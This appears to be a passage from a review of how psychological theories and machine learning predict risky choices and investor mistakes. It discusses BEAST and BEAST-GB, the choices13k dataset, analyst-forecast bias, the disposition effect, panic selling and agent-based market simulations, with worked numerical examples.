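EV is a gamble's expected value, or average payoff. ST is the average of a few outcomes the person imagines, and e is random noise, which the model sets to zero when one gamble is plainly better. Each imagined outcome comes from one of four sampling tools. *How Many Mechanisms?*, a 2026 study of parsimony in theories of risky choice, lists the model's calibrated values, under which a person imagines at most three outcomes per gamble. Before feedback, on average about half of the imagined outcomes come from the three biased tools.

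A question from a later online experiment, reproduced in *SimBench* (2025), illustrates this. Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 otherwise. Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 otherwise. The expected value is $24.65 for A and $21.10 for B, a difference of $3.55.

| Sampling tool | What the person imagines | How A compares with B |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Outcomes at their stated chances | $3 or $5 better in 95% of draws, $22 worse in 5% |
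| Uniform | Every outcome equally likely | $3 better in half of draws, $22 worse in half |
| Contingent pessimism | The worst outcome | $22 worse |
| Sign | Only whether the outcome is a gain or a loss | Equal in 95% of draws, worse in 5% |

In each draw, the person imagines good luck on both machines or bad luck on both, so the table compares A's loss with B's lower prize. People who imagine one outcome, use a biased tool half the time and have no noise would choose B whenever the draw puts A $22 behind, which happens in about 28% of cases. BEAST therefore predicts a split between the machines without assuming that people consistently misjudge the 5% chance.

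Prospect theory values each gamble separately. With the median parameters Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, A is worth about 13.7 and B about 14.7, so the theory predicts that everybody will choose B. With the parameters Plonsky and colleagues fitted to the competition's data, and a formula that turns the difference into a probability, it predicts that about 59% will choose A. The two sets of parameters give opposite predictions for an ordinary question, which is a practical reason not to copy the 1992 estimates into a model of investors.

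BEAST also makes the appeal of one gamble depend on the other. For example, a person anticipates regret when A's bad outcome looks painful only because B would have paid $21. Most classical theories leave this out.

### Why a theory's prediction adds to its ingredients

The winning entry used gradient boosting, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the ones before. Its inputs included the numbers that define the problem and features taken from BEAST's mechanisms, such as how much more often A would pay more than B than the reverse. It also received BEAST's prediction of how many people would choose B. When Plonsky and colleagues removed either the BEAST features or BEAST's prediction, accuracy fell.

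The benefit of the finished prediction is not obvious, since it contains no information beyond the ingredients. In an older study that points the other way, Hillel Einhorn asked pathologists to examine biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, list the important signs and predict survival. A statistical formula that combined the signs predicted survival far better than the pathologists did, and adding their predictions to the formula did not always improve it.

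The difference probably comes from having too little data for the number of possible combinations. Twelve ingredients that are each present or absent can combine in 4,096 ways, and the competition provided 210 training problems. A program with so few examples cannot learn how pessimism, regret and expected value trade off in every kind of problem. BEAST's prediction gives it a reasonable combination to start from, so the trees only have to learn where that combination goes wrong. The winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so the corrections were mostly small.

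A later test supports this account. In the April 2024 revision, Plonsky and colleagues trained the same kind of model, now called BEAST-GB, on nearly 10,000 problems. With the full training data, removing BEAST's prediction made no significant difference. Removing the psychological features increased the mean squared error to 0.00877, and removing both raised it to 0.00915. With enough examples, the model could learn how to combine the psychological features but could not fully derive them from the data.

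The choice of theory also matters. In 2019, Plonsky and colleagues compared several theories on choices people made before receiving any feedback, using 182 problems for training and 48 for testing. They scored each theory alone and then as an input to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Theory | ENO alone | ENO as an input |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.24 | 16.75 |
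| Cumulative prospect theory, with random variation in choices | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, without it | 0.97 | 6.13 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.20 | 4.51 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.57 | 3.72 |

According to the theory of decision by sampling, people tally simple comparisons between amounts and between probabilities. According to the priority heuristic, they compare the worst outcomes, then the chances of those outcomes, then the best outcomes, and stop when one comparison decides the choice. A score below 1 means that one other person's choices would predict better than the theory. The theories that score below 1 predict that everybody chooses the same gamble, but people's choices are split.

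BEAST scored more than twice as high as the next-best theory, even though the comparison should have put it at a disadvantage. Its main assumptions concern the effects of feedback, and the test used the kind of problem for which prospect theory was designed. Plonsky and colleagues fitted the adjustable rival theories to exactly the kind of choice being tested, while BEAST's training data also included choices after feedback and problems with hidden probabilities.

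A theory can also be a good input when its own predictions are bad. A decision tree only needs the theory to put problems in a useful order, so a forecast that is always too high works as well as an accurate one. The 2024 revision includes an extreme case, from 15 experiments that He, Analytis and Bhatia had assembled for a comparison of theories. Plonsky and colleagues measured completeness, the share of predictable variation that a model captures:

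completeness = (random guessing's error − model's error) / (random guessing's error − unavoidable error)

Completeness is the share of the avoidable error in guessing that a model eliminates. The unavoidable error is the sampling noise in the observed averages. If guessing has an error of 0.080, the noise is 0.005 and the model's error is 0.010, completeness is 0.070/0.075, or 93%. On the 15 experiments, BEAST alone reached only 36%, compared with 93.8% for the best version of prospect theory. BEAST-GB, which used BEAST's predictions as an input, reached 94.8%. BEAST had ranked the problems well (a rank correlation of 0.819) but greatly overstated how much people respond to expected value.

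### What more data changes

The competition's data were small by the standards of machine learning. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used a much larger online dataset, choices13k, which contains about 13,000 problems. They analysed 9,831 of these, training neural networks on about 9,000 and testing them on the rest, and repeated this 50 times.

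Each network could learn only what a particular theory allows. One network could learn any curve for the value of money but had to combine payoffs and probabilities as expected utility theory does. Peterson and colleagues then loosened the restrictions step by step. Accuracy here is the share of problems in which the model and the majority of participants favoured the same gamble.

| Network | What it can learn | Accuracy |
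|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The value of each payoff | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The value of each payoff and the weight of each probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Which of two value curves and two weighting curves suits each problem | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted | Any pattern, including comparisons between the two gambles | 84.81% |

The unrestricted network predicted choices best, but only with plenty of data. With as few problems as earlier experiments had used, researchers' handwritten theories usually did better. BEAST led at that scale but fell behind as the data grew.

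The result still gives psychological theory some support. The mixture of theories predicted choices almost as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data, and the curves it learned resembled those in existing theories. One value curve gave losses more weight than gains, while the other treated them alike. One weighting curve exaggerated small probabilities, while the other left them unchanged. People seem to behave as prospect theory describes in some problems and more like expected utility maximisers in others. The best predictors of which value curve applied were the highest and lowest payoffs and how much the outcomes varied.

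*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports that an automated search, which tried many equations on choices13k, rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory. Its version of prospect theory was 82.4% accurate, about the same as the network's 82.33%.

Peterson and colleagues used theories as restrictions. A restriction rules out every pattern that the theory omits, which makes predictions worse once the dataset is large enough to reveal those patterns. A theory used as an input doesn't have this problem, because the program can ignore it where it doesn't help. This may explain why BEAST-GB, which uses theory as an input, later predicted choices13k more accurately than the unrestricted network. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November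 2025, also reports that BEAST-GB was more accurate. The completeness and error figures given here for BEAST-GB come from the April 2024 revision.

A theory can also supply training data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), the paper that introduced choices13k, proposed training a network on choices simulated by BEAST before training it on human ones. The network's predictions then start out roughly like human choices, and it needs fewer real examples to correct them.

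### Noisier choices online

To reach its size, choices13k recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, instead of the laboratory students used in the earlier competitions. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested whether a network trained on one group could predict the other's choices. The laboratory data came from a 2015 competition with 150 problems. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, on test problems.

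| Training data | Laboratory test | Online test |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, after practice on BEAST's choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| The same network, with added decision noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Online | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Online, after practice on BEAST's choices | 1.38 | 1.00 |

The laboratory-trained network's error was five times as large on the online test. The network trained on online data did worse on the laboratory problems than on the online ones, despite its far larger training set. If laboratory and online participants had chosen in the same way, the larger dataset should have helped on both tests.

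The online answers were closer to an even split, even when one gamble was better in every respect. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some participants were guessing. If a share g of people choose at random, the observed rate is

observed rate = 0.5g + (1 − g) × p

where p is the rate among everybody else. If p is 90% and three people in ten guess, the observed rate falls to 78%. Thomas and colleagues added guessing of this kind, along with some extra randomness in the remaining choices, to the laboratory network. This accounted for more than half of the difference between the datasets and cut the error on the online test from 2.77 to 1.53.

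Part of what the unrestricted network learned from choices13k may therefore be how inattentive people answer online questions. The pattern may still apply to investors, since an online broker's customers may be inattentive too. But the accuracy figures come from these participants and this payment scheme. The payment scheme is a particular concern for studying losses. Participants earned a bonus of 10% of the payoff from one gamble, and no bonus if the payoff was negative, so a loss of $1 and a loss of $40 had the same effect on their pay.

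Practice on BEAST's choices also reduced the online network's error, by 23% on the online test and 29% on the laboratory test. With the network design that Peterson and colleagues had used, however, practice reduced the laboratory error by only 9% and made no difference to the online test.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur is an attempt to replace separate theories with one general model. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes how Centaur's developers further trained a large language model on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. Centaur can attempt any experiment that a researcher can describe in words. It also predicted behaviour in several kinds of experiment used as extra tests, and did so more consistently than smaller models and models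 without the additional training.

Critics have questioned what this success means. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on whether Centaur can truly simulate human cognition, and another on the limits of prediction as explanation. A language model was probably trained on text about famous experiments, including the standard demonstrations that people violate expected utility. Its good predictions on similar problems could therefore come partly from published results, much as a model can reproduce a share price from its training text. Unpublished experiments would be a better test because their results could not have been in that text.

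A model that predicts people's choices well in new experiments may still not explain them. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (2024), illustrate this with a buyer who judges a car by yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is electric. Suppose only some attributes matter to her, and she buys if enough of those are present. A program can quickly find a set of decimal weights that predicts her choices. But computer scientists believe that no efficient method can, in every case, find the simple rule, in which each weight is 0 or 1. This may not matter to a forecaster, but it matters to an adviser who wants to tell a client which mistake she is making.

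### Carrying a model to new lotteries

Thomas and colleagues found that networks lose accuracy when the participants and setting change. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, asked whether economic models lose less. They predicted certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people consider as good as given gambles. They compared two economic models, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with two machine-learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression. The machine-learning methods were given no theory and are black boxes, meaning that their workings are hard to interpret.

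Andrews and colleagues trained each model on some groups of participants, tested it on another group, and repeated this for many combinations. The spread of the errors gives a forecast interval, a range that should contain the model's error in a new group with a chosen probability. The black boxes predicted better than the economic models within a single group, but across groups their intervals were wider and extended to much higher errors. The intervals overlapped, so the economic models were not better in every case, but they were less likely to make very large errors.

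Andrews and colleagues found that the economic models' advantage over black-box models came mainly from predicting choices about new gambles, rather than the choices of new people. When the groups being compared had faced the same gambles, the advantage almost vanished, and when they had faced entirely different gambles, it grew. The black-box models' weaker performance therefore doesn't seem to come from memorising quirks of the people they were trained on.

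A random forest, for example, predicts by averaging answers from its training data, so if no gamble in those data was worth more than 100, it can never predict more than 100. Prospect theory's formula applies to any amount, so its prediction for a larger gamble may be wrong but will rarely be absurd.

These results fit those for BEAST-GB, which combines both approaches. In the April 2024 revision, Plonsky and colleagues trained it on 14 of the 15 experiments and predicted the one left out. Its completeness averaged 85.3%, without any data from that experiment's participants or problems. For problems that appeared in more than one experiment, they also compared BEAST-GB with a strong alternative, the choice rate observed for the same problem in another experiment. BEAST-GB's squared error was 10% lower, so smoothing over thousands of related choices was more useful than a direct but noisy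 observation from another setting.

It is a reasonable guess that BEAST-GB would outperform theory-free methods on the test of Andrews and colleagues, but nobody has yet run that comparison. The ranking of the theories also depends on which gambles are used to test them. Agassi and Plonsky found that BEAST did poorly on gambles that researchers designed to bring out particular effects, but a more flexible version outperformed all 58 competing theories in the two datasets that contained only randomly chosen gambles. The designers of BEAST work in the same research group, and they argue that random gambles are the fairer sample. Neither kind of gamble is obviously representative of investments.

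### From stated lotteries to investments

People choosing between lotteries in an experiment are told the payoffs and usually the probabilities, but people buying shares are told neither. To apply any of these theories to a share purchase, a researcher first has to guess what the buyer thought might happen, and that guess can matter more than the choice of theory. Under prospect theory with the 1992 values, a loss with a 1% chance gets a weight of about 4%, and one with a 5% chance gets about 11%. Two buyers with identical attitudes to risk could therefore react very differently to the same share because one thinks a crash is five times as likely. With only their trades as data, a model cannot separate the buyers' beliefs from their attitudes to risk.

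Investors also read descriptions instead of tables of odds. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) studies choices between gambles described in words. BEAST needs numbers as inputs, so the researchers used it indirectly, for example by training language models on 20,000 numerical choices that BEAST had labelled, or by writing prompts that gave a model one of BEAST's tendencies as a personality. Investment reports pose further difficulties, including facts the reader may doubt and an author who wants to sell something.

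Feedback also differs. In the competition, people saw within seconds what both gambles had paid, and BEAST succeeds partly because it draws on research into how people learn from such results. Investors may wait years to learn whether a purchase was wise, see the outcome only once, and can blame the market for it. They also choose among thousands of shares, use money they need, and remember the price they paid.

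One network's error rose fivefold when the participants changed from students to online workers, even though the question format stayed the same. Moving from gambles to shares changes far more than the participants. A theory-free model trained on lottery choices would have to extrapolate well beyond its data, which is where Andrews and colleagues found such methods weakest. These results suggest that a modeller with few investor records should start with a theory and let machine learning correct it. With millions of records from the same broker, the theory will probably matter less until the market enters conditions that the records do not cover.

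## Can models detect and predict investors' mistakes?

Predicting what investors will do is easier than showing that they are making a mistake, because researchers rarely know what the correct belief was. Some use a machine-learning model's forecast in its place. Others look in trading records for patterns that are hard to justify, such as selling investments that have gained value and keeping those that have lost it. Both approaches have found errors that large groups share, but identifying which individual is about to make one is much harder.

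### A machine forecast as the benchmark

Some events surprise everybody, so a wrong forecast isn't necessarily biased. It is a predictable mistake only if information available at the time pointed to a better forecast. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, used machine learning to estimate what that information implied. The researcher takes a human forecast made on a known date, trains a model only on data available by then, and has the model forecast the same quantity. The gap between the two forecasts is a candidate error. If outcomes are closer to the model's forecasts over many dates, people could have done better with public information. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma found that people's forecasts of inflation and economic growth swung widely between optimism and pessimism, and that even professionals relied too much on their own judgement.

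*The Prestakes of Stock Market Investing* (Bianchi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to company earnings and share returns. "Prestakes" is the paper's word for predictable mistakes. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026), the team trained the model on data from 1970 to 2005, then made a forecast for each period up to 2023 using only what investors could have known at that point. The inputs included 92 economic indicators, 147 financial variables, surprises in the central bank's decisions, and the tone of about a million *Wall Street Journal* articles. The model could depart from the survey forecast only if doing so had improved accuracy in a validation period just before.

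The machine's forecasts of company earnings growth were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's. If accuracy here means mean squared error, the typical error was about 39% smaller. Analysts expected healthy growth in most years and missed the depth of the 2008 collapse, when earnings fell by about a third. Survey forecasts at the time mostly followed recent averages, which is a form of overextrapolation. The machine's forecasts also responded to credit risk and Treasury markets, which had moved before earnings fell, but its forecasts too lagged at major turning points.

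The machine was also 26% to 35% more accurate than surveys of private investors, finance executives and professional forecasters at predicting share returns over the next year. Those surveys were a weak baseline, because respondents rarely predicted that shares would do worse than Treasury bills. Beating them doesn't show that the machine would beat the historical average, which most predictors of the whole market have failed to do.

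A strategy that held shares only when the model forecast a return above that of Treasury bills earned 4.6% a year more than its market risk would justify. Also betting against the market when the model forecast a loss raised the figure to 9%. Both figures depend on a handful of turbulent periods between 2005 and 2023, when most of the gains came.

### Optimism about individual companies

Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, had earlier compared analysts' earnings forecasts for individual companies with those of a random forest of 2,000 decision trees. They retrained the model over time, mostly on the latest year of data. Its inputs were a company's past earnings and share price, 67 financial ratios, four economic indicators and the analysts' forecasts. The table shows average earnings per share in dollars from 1986 to 2019.

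| Forecast horizon | Actual earnings | Analysts' forecast | Machine's forecast | Machine's reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.290 | 6% |
| Two quarters | 0.323 | 0.376 | 0.323 | 8% |
| Three quarters | 0.341 | 0.413 | 0.343 | 8% |
| One year | 1.167 | 1.320 | 1.194 | 2% |
| Two years | 1.387 | 1.771 | 1.384 | 6% |

Analysts were too optimistic at every horizon, and their two-year forecasts were 28% too high on average. The machine-learning model removed nearly all of this optimism, yet its squared errors were only 2% to 8% smaller than the analysts'. Most of the error in forecasting a single company comes from news that neither analysts nor models could have predicted.

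At the longer horizons, a much simpler correction would have worked about as well as the random forest. Subtracting the average excess of $0.384 from every two-year forecast would have cut the analysts' mean squared error from 2.009 to about 1.86, slightly below the random forest's 1.897. This comparison favours the simple method, because nobody knew that average in advance. But an analyst could have kept a running estimate of past optimism, and a machine-learning benchmark should beat a correction based on that estimate before anyone credits its complexity for the improvement.

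The 63% improvement that Bianchi and colleagues report is probably so much larger because they forecast earnings for the market as a whole, where companies' random errors mostly cancel out but a shared bias remains. Suppose each company's forecast has an independent random error with a variance of 1, and all forecasts are too high by 0.4. For one company, the shared optimism accounts for 0.16 of a mean squared error of 1.16, or 14%. When the forecasts are averaged over 100 companies, the variance of the random error falls to 0.01, and the optimism accounts for 94% of the mean squared error.

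To connect the errors with share prices, van Binsbergen and colleagues define

bias = (analysts' forecast − machine's forecast) / share price

Bias is the analysts' earnings forecast minus the machine's, divided by the share price. If analysts expect earnings of $2.00, the machine forecasts $1.70 and the share costs $20, the bias is 0.015. Each month, shares were sorted into five groups by average bias across horizons. The group with the least optimistic forecasts returned 1.32% a month, while the most optimistic group lost 0.14%. This is consistent with investors sharing the analysts' optimism, overpaying, and losing money when earnings disappoint. Companies with the most inflated forecasts also issued more shares, much as Baker and Wurgler's account of sentiment predicts.

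The gap would be harder to profit from than the figures suggest, because they exclude trading costs, most of the return came in the first months after sorting, and the over-optimistic forecasts tended to concern small, volatile companies, which are expensive to sell short. The result also does not extend easily to the whole market. Iachan and Riva (2024), in *Subjective beliefs, disagreement, and market return predictability*, tested whether analysts' long-term growth forecasts and their disagreements predicted market returns. They found limited evidence that they did, and it depended on the specification and the period.

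### Could anyone have known?

A machine is an unfair benchmark if it uses knowledge that people could not have had. Both teams guarded against this look-ahead bias in their data by using only figures published by each forecast date. Van Binsbergen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an earlier linear method, whose input variables were chosen partly because researchers already knew that they had worked. Most or all of its ability to predict returns disappeared after the 2000s.

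Even with restricted data, the method still benefits from hindsight. The forecasts begin in 1986, but random forests date from 2001. An analyst in 1990 had the numbers but not the algorithm or the computing power to use it. The gap between her forecast and the machine's measures what the information allowed in principle, so it is a severe standard for judging her irrational. The same is true of comparisons with models that process a million newspaper articles, which no person could weigh.

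Researchers also choose among many models after seeing which ones work. *Expectations Matter* reports that 80% of the machine forecasts of company earnings it tested failed to beat analysts. The most accurate model consistently beat them, mainly by correcting predictable biases in their earlier errors. An analyst in the 1990s would have had to pick that model without knowing the results. The benchmark may therefore look better partly because researchers selected it in hindsight, even when every input is clean.

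People have information that models lack. *Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2021) found that analysts beat statistical forecasts at short horizons but did worse than them at longer ones. *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?* (Ye, 2025) compared human and machine forecasts across 47 national markets and found that the human ones held up better where companies were more transparent and data richer. Analysts' forecasts were the most important input to the random forest of van Binsbergen and colleagues, so their benchmark is better understood as a corrected human forecast than as a rival to human judgement.

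*Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) questions the tests that economists use to diagnose bias. Most forecasting programs use regularisation, which pulls estimates towards zero to reduce the influence of chance patterns in limited data. Suppose earnings rise by $1 for every $1 of some signal, but a forecaster with few data uses $0.80 to be cautious. When the signal is $10, she forecasts a rise of $8, but earnings rise by $10 on average. Because the signal predicts her $2 error, a standard test would conclude that she underreacts, although her caution may have been the best policy given her data. The paper finds that rational forecasters who regularise optimally fail such tests systematically. Its machine forecasts of earnings had almost no bias one year ahead but overreacted strongly in other cases.

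Finally, an analyst's published forecast may differ from what she believes. She may soften bad news to stay on good terms with a company's managers, and an investor who relies on her forecast is then mistaken even though she is not. Van Binsbergen and colleagues take no position on why forecasts are biased, and their measure includes both honest errors and distortions caused by incentives.

### Measuring the disposition effect

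An account shows what an investor paid for each share and when she sold it, so a researcher can measure the disposition effect without guessing at her forecasts. Odean (1998), in *Are investors reluctant to realize their losses?*, set the standard method with records from 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker. On each day that an investor sells something, the researcher sorts all her holdings into gains and losses relative to the purchase price, and notes which she sold ("realised") and which she kept ("paper"). Then

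PGR = realised gains / (realised gains + paper gains)

PLR = realised losses / (realised losses + paper losses)

PGR is the proportion of gains realised and PLR the proportion of losses realised. A PGR above the PLR indicates a disposition effect. Here is an invented investor who sells on two days, with prices unchanged in between:

| Share | Bought at | Price now | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
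| A | 50 | 60 | Sold | |
| B | 20 | 26 | Kept | Sold |
| C | 80 | 88 | Kept | Kept |
| D | 40 | 44 | Kept | Kept |
| E | 30 | 24 | Kept | Sold |
| F | 100 | 90 | Kept | Kept |
| G | 60 | 45 | Kept | Kept |

She realised two gains, A and B. Her paper gains were B, C and D on the first day and C and D on the second, five in all, so her PGR is 2/7, or 0.29. She realised one loss and had three paper losses on the first day and two on the second, so her PLR is 1/6, or 0.17. She sold twice as many winners as losers, but she also had more winners to sell, so counting sales alone would have exaggerated her preference for selling winners. Adjusting for this matters most in a rising market, when almost every holding is a winner.

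EarnForex's *Disposition to Keep Losses and Cut Winners* gives Odean's overall selling rates as 0.148 for gains and 0.098 for losses, so his investors were about one and a half times as likely to sell a winner as a loser. Neither the wish to rebalance a portfolio nor the higher cost of trading low-priced shares explained the pattern. *Disposition effect, investor sophistication and taxes* (Boolell-Gunesh, Broihanne and Merli, 2009), a study of French investors, reports that those most prone to the disposition effect earn poor returns afterwards.

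The measure works far better for a group of investors than for one investor. The invented investor's gap of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.23, so it could easily be due to chance. An investor whose true rates equalled Odean's averages would need roughly 340 observations of winners and as many of losers for the gap to reach two standard errors. With seven holdings, the investor would have to sell on about 100 different days to produce that many. A broker could use a program to estimate the bias for its customers as a group and still be unable to tell most of them whether they have it.

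A gap between PGR and PLR also doesn't show why investors sell. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, found that the probability of selling forms a V when plotted against the size of the gain or loss. Soon after buying, investors were much more likely to sell a big loser than a small one, and there was little sign of a jump in selling where a loss becomes a gain. If investors simply hated admitting defeat, they should have been least likely to sell the big losers. The V can still produce a PGR above the PLR if selling rises faster with gains than with losses. Engelberg and co-authors, using Odean's data, found a large disposition effect only when the rest of the portfolio was losing money, as if people sold a winner to console themselves. A predictive model should therefore receive the size of each gain or loss, how long the investor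 has held the share, and the state of the investor's other holdings, because a single winner-or-loser label would omit most of this information.

### Sentiment and realised returns

*Social media sentiment and retail trading behaviour* (2026), by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), links positive sentiment on social media to net selling and realised gains among retail investors, and divided opinion to net buying and realised losses. ESMA suggests that investors may be locking in gains early and missing further rises.

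The pattern could arise even if no investor read the posts. Suppose a company wins a large contract and its shares rise by 8%. Its supporters post positive messages, and an investor who had already planned to sell at that price does so at a profit. The data would show positive sentiment, a realised gain and net selling, all caused by the contract. Similarly, a sharp fall could divide opinion over whether the shares are a bargain, while some holders sell at a loss and others buy more. ESMA's *Social media sentiment impact on EU equity prices* (2024) had already found that sentiment and returns move together in the very short term, which makes this explanation plausible.

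Investors who realise gains on good days show the disposition effect only if they sell a larger proportion of their winners than of their losers, and checking this requires data on the shares they kept. Selling after a rise is a mistake only if the price usually keeps rising.

The French market regulator, the AMF, reached a different result for shares in the CAC 40 index between January and November 2024. French retail investors bought when prices fell and sold when they rose. They traded more as the number of posts on X, formerly Twitter, increased, and the rise was twice as large among clients under 35 and clients of app-based brokers. The tone of the posts appeared to make no difference. The AMF also accounted for share prices and company announcements, so tone may matter little once a study allows for the price movements behind it. However, the two regulators measured different outcomes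 in different markets, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other.

De Giorgi, Hirt and Schuettler tried to isolate cause with a method called double machine learning, applied to attention on r/wallstreetbets and the number of people holding each share on the trading app Robinhood. One model predicts attention from a large set of other variables, and a second predicts the number of holders from the same set. The researcher then compares what the two models failed to predict:

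holders − predicted holders = θ × (attention − predicted attention) + error

Here θ is the effect of attention. Wagner and Metzler's stricter test of their Reddit index used a similar idea with a simpler model. De Giorgi and colleagues found that attention increased the number of people holding a share, and that the effect grew with the amount of attention. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, but it assumes that the other variables capture everything that drives both attention and ownership. A television rumour that sent people to both Reddit and Robinhood would still look like an effect of Reddit. The result also doesn't show that investors made a mistake, since an increase in owners isn't one in itself.

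### Predicting panic sales

An investor who sells nearly everything in a crash may be making a costly mistake, and a broker that predicted the sale could call her first. In *When Do Investors Freak Out?*, Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2021) studied 653,455 accounts belonging to 298,556 American households. They defined a panic sale as a fall of at least 90% in a household's share holdings within a month, with trades accounting for at least half of the fall. A household whose holdings drop from $100,000 to $8,000 in a month meets this definition if sales account for at least $46,000 of the drop. Because of the trading condition, a market crash alone doesn't count as panic. But the definition doesn't require the market to have fallen, so it also includes people who sold their shares to buy a house.

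Panic sales are rare, involving about 0.1% of investors at any point, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Don't Panic Over Panic Selling* (2021), but they become disproportionately common in sharp downturns. Men, people over 45, people who were married or divorced, and people with dependents were more likely to panic sell, as were investors who rated their own investment experience or knowledge as excellent. Selling by that last group looks like overconfidence, though experienced investors may also hold more shares and have more to lose.

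Elkind and colleagues trained a five-layer neural network to predict panic sales one month ahead from market conditions and the investor's personal details and financial history. On data not used in training, the network correctly identified 69.5% of the investors who went on to panic and 81.5% of those who did not.

The network's 70% detection rate and 18.5% false-positive rate are less useful than they sound because panic is so rare. If 100 of 100,000 investors will panic next month, the network would flag about 70 of them, along with about 18,480 who would have stayed calm. A flagged investor would therefore have only about a 0.38% chance of panicking, nearly four times the average. Sending a reassuring message to all 18,550 would cost little, but restricting their accounts would restrict hundreds of calm investors for each panic it prevented. The network's overall accuracy is also lower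 than that of a program that always predicts calm, which would be right 99.9% of the time but identify none of the investors who panic.

The two rates also don't measure how much the personal information contributes. Since panic sales cluster in downturns, a rule that flags everyone after a sharp market fall would catch many of them. Comparing the network with that rule would show whether the network can predict which investors will panic or only when panic is likely.

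Selling protected investors while the crisis lasted, and the main cost came from staying out too long afterwards. Suppose an investor sells when her shares have fallen from $100,000 to $80,000, and the market then falls until they would have been worth $65,000. If she returns at that point, she is well ahead. If she waits until they would have been worth $95,000, she has missed a gain of $15,000. Of the panic sellers in the study, 58% returned to the market within half a year, but about 31% had not put the money back into risky assets by the end of the period the records cover. A broker might therefore do more good by contacting people after they sell than by trying to predict who will, because the broker knows who has sold and those investors have yet to decide when to return.

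### What a small questionnaire can tell

Researchers without access to brokerage records often survey investors instead. *Behavioral Prediction of Mongolian Investors using Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) reduces survey answers to three factors: reaction to the market and short-term trends, sensitivity to news and company fundamentals, and attitude to risk combined with self-confidence. It then clusters the respondents into independent risk seekers, reactive traders and cautious investors who look at fundamentals. Three types of model use the factors to predict whether each person would buy or sell.

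Logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, reached an accuracy of 76.5% and an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.707, beating a random forest and gradient boosting. It adds up the weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen buyer a higher buying score than a randomly chosen seller, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simple models often do better on small surveys because flexible ones find patterns that hold only for the people surveyed.

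An AUC of 0.707 is modest, and in a small sample it is also imprecise. With 60 people in the test group, for instance, its standard error would be about 0.07, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.57 and 0.85. A gap of a few points between two algorithms would then be meaningless. The accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. If the published precision of 0.72 and recall of 0.69 describe one of the two answers, they imply that about 41% of respondents gave that answer, so always predicting the other one would have been right about 59% of the time.

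All three models used the same psychological factors, so comparing them cannot show whether psychology adds anything to predictors such as age, wealth and recent returns. The inputs also came from the survey, and people's descriptions of themselves may not match their trades. Someone who thinks of herself as calm and independent can still sell everything in a crash, as the self-declared experts in the brokerage data did. The model can also correctly predict a decision to buy or sell even if the decision was not a mistake.

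## Can simulated traders reproduce bubbles and herding?

Trading records show what investors did, but not what the price would have been if they had behaved differently. Researchers can test this in an artificial market with an agent-based model, because they write the traders' rules and can change one while keeping the others. Older models use short formulas as rules, and newer ones let large language models (LLMs) decide what to buy and sell. Both can produce bubbles, but very different traders can produce the same bubble, so a realistic price path is weak evidence about why real prices rise.

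### Traders who follow value and traders who follow trends

Many older models combine two views of the future. Fundamentalists expect the price to return to fundamental value, and chartists expect the recent trend to continue. Chiarella and Iori gave every trader a mixture of both views plus some random noise. Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, write such a trader's forecast of the return per time step as

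forecast = [F × ln(V/P)/T + C × ln(P/P′)/S + N × noise] / (F + C + N)

Here V is fundamental value, P is the current price and P′ is the price S steps ago. T is the number of steps the price should take to return to V, and F, C and N are the trader's weights on value, trend and noise.

Suppose the value is 300, the price has risen from 300 to 330 over the past 100 steps, T is 200, and there is no noise. A trader who gives value three times as much weight as the trend expects a price of about 326 in 100 steps. A trader with the opposite weights expects about 350. If enough traders are like the second, their buying extends the trend and raises their next forecasts.

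Models of this kind reproduce some regularities of real markets, where extreme returns are more common than a bell curve implies (fat tails), large moves tend to follow large moves (volatility clustering), and trading is heavier when prices move a lot. Hashimoto and colleagues found all three in a simulation of 1,000 such traders, but their test required only that each measure be positive. The correlation between volume and the size of price moves was 0.07 in the simulation and 0.46 in 18 Japanese shares. The correlation between the sizes of moves five minutes apart was 0.02 in the simulation and 0.14 in the real data.

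### A laboratory market with a known value

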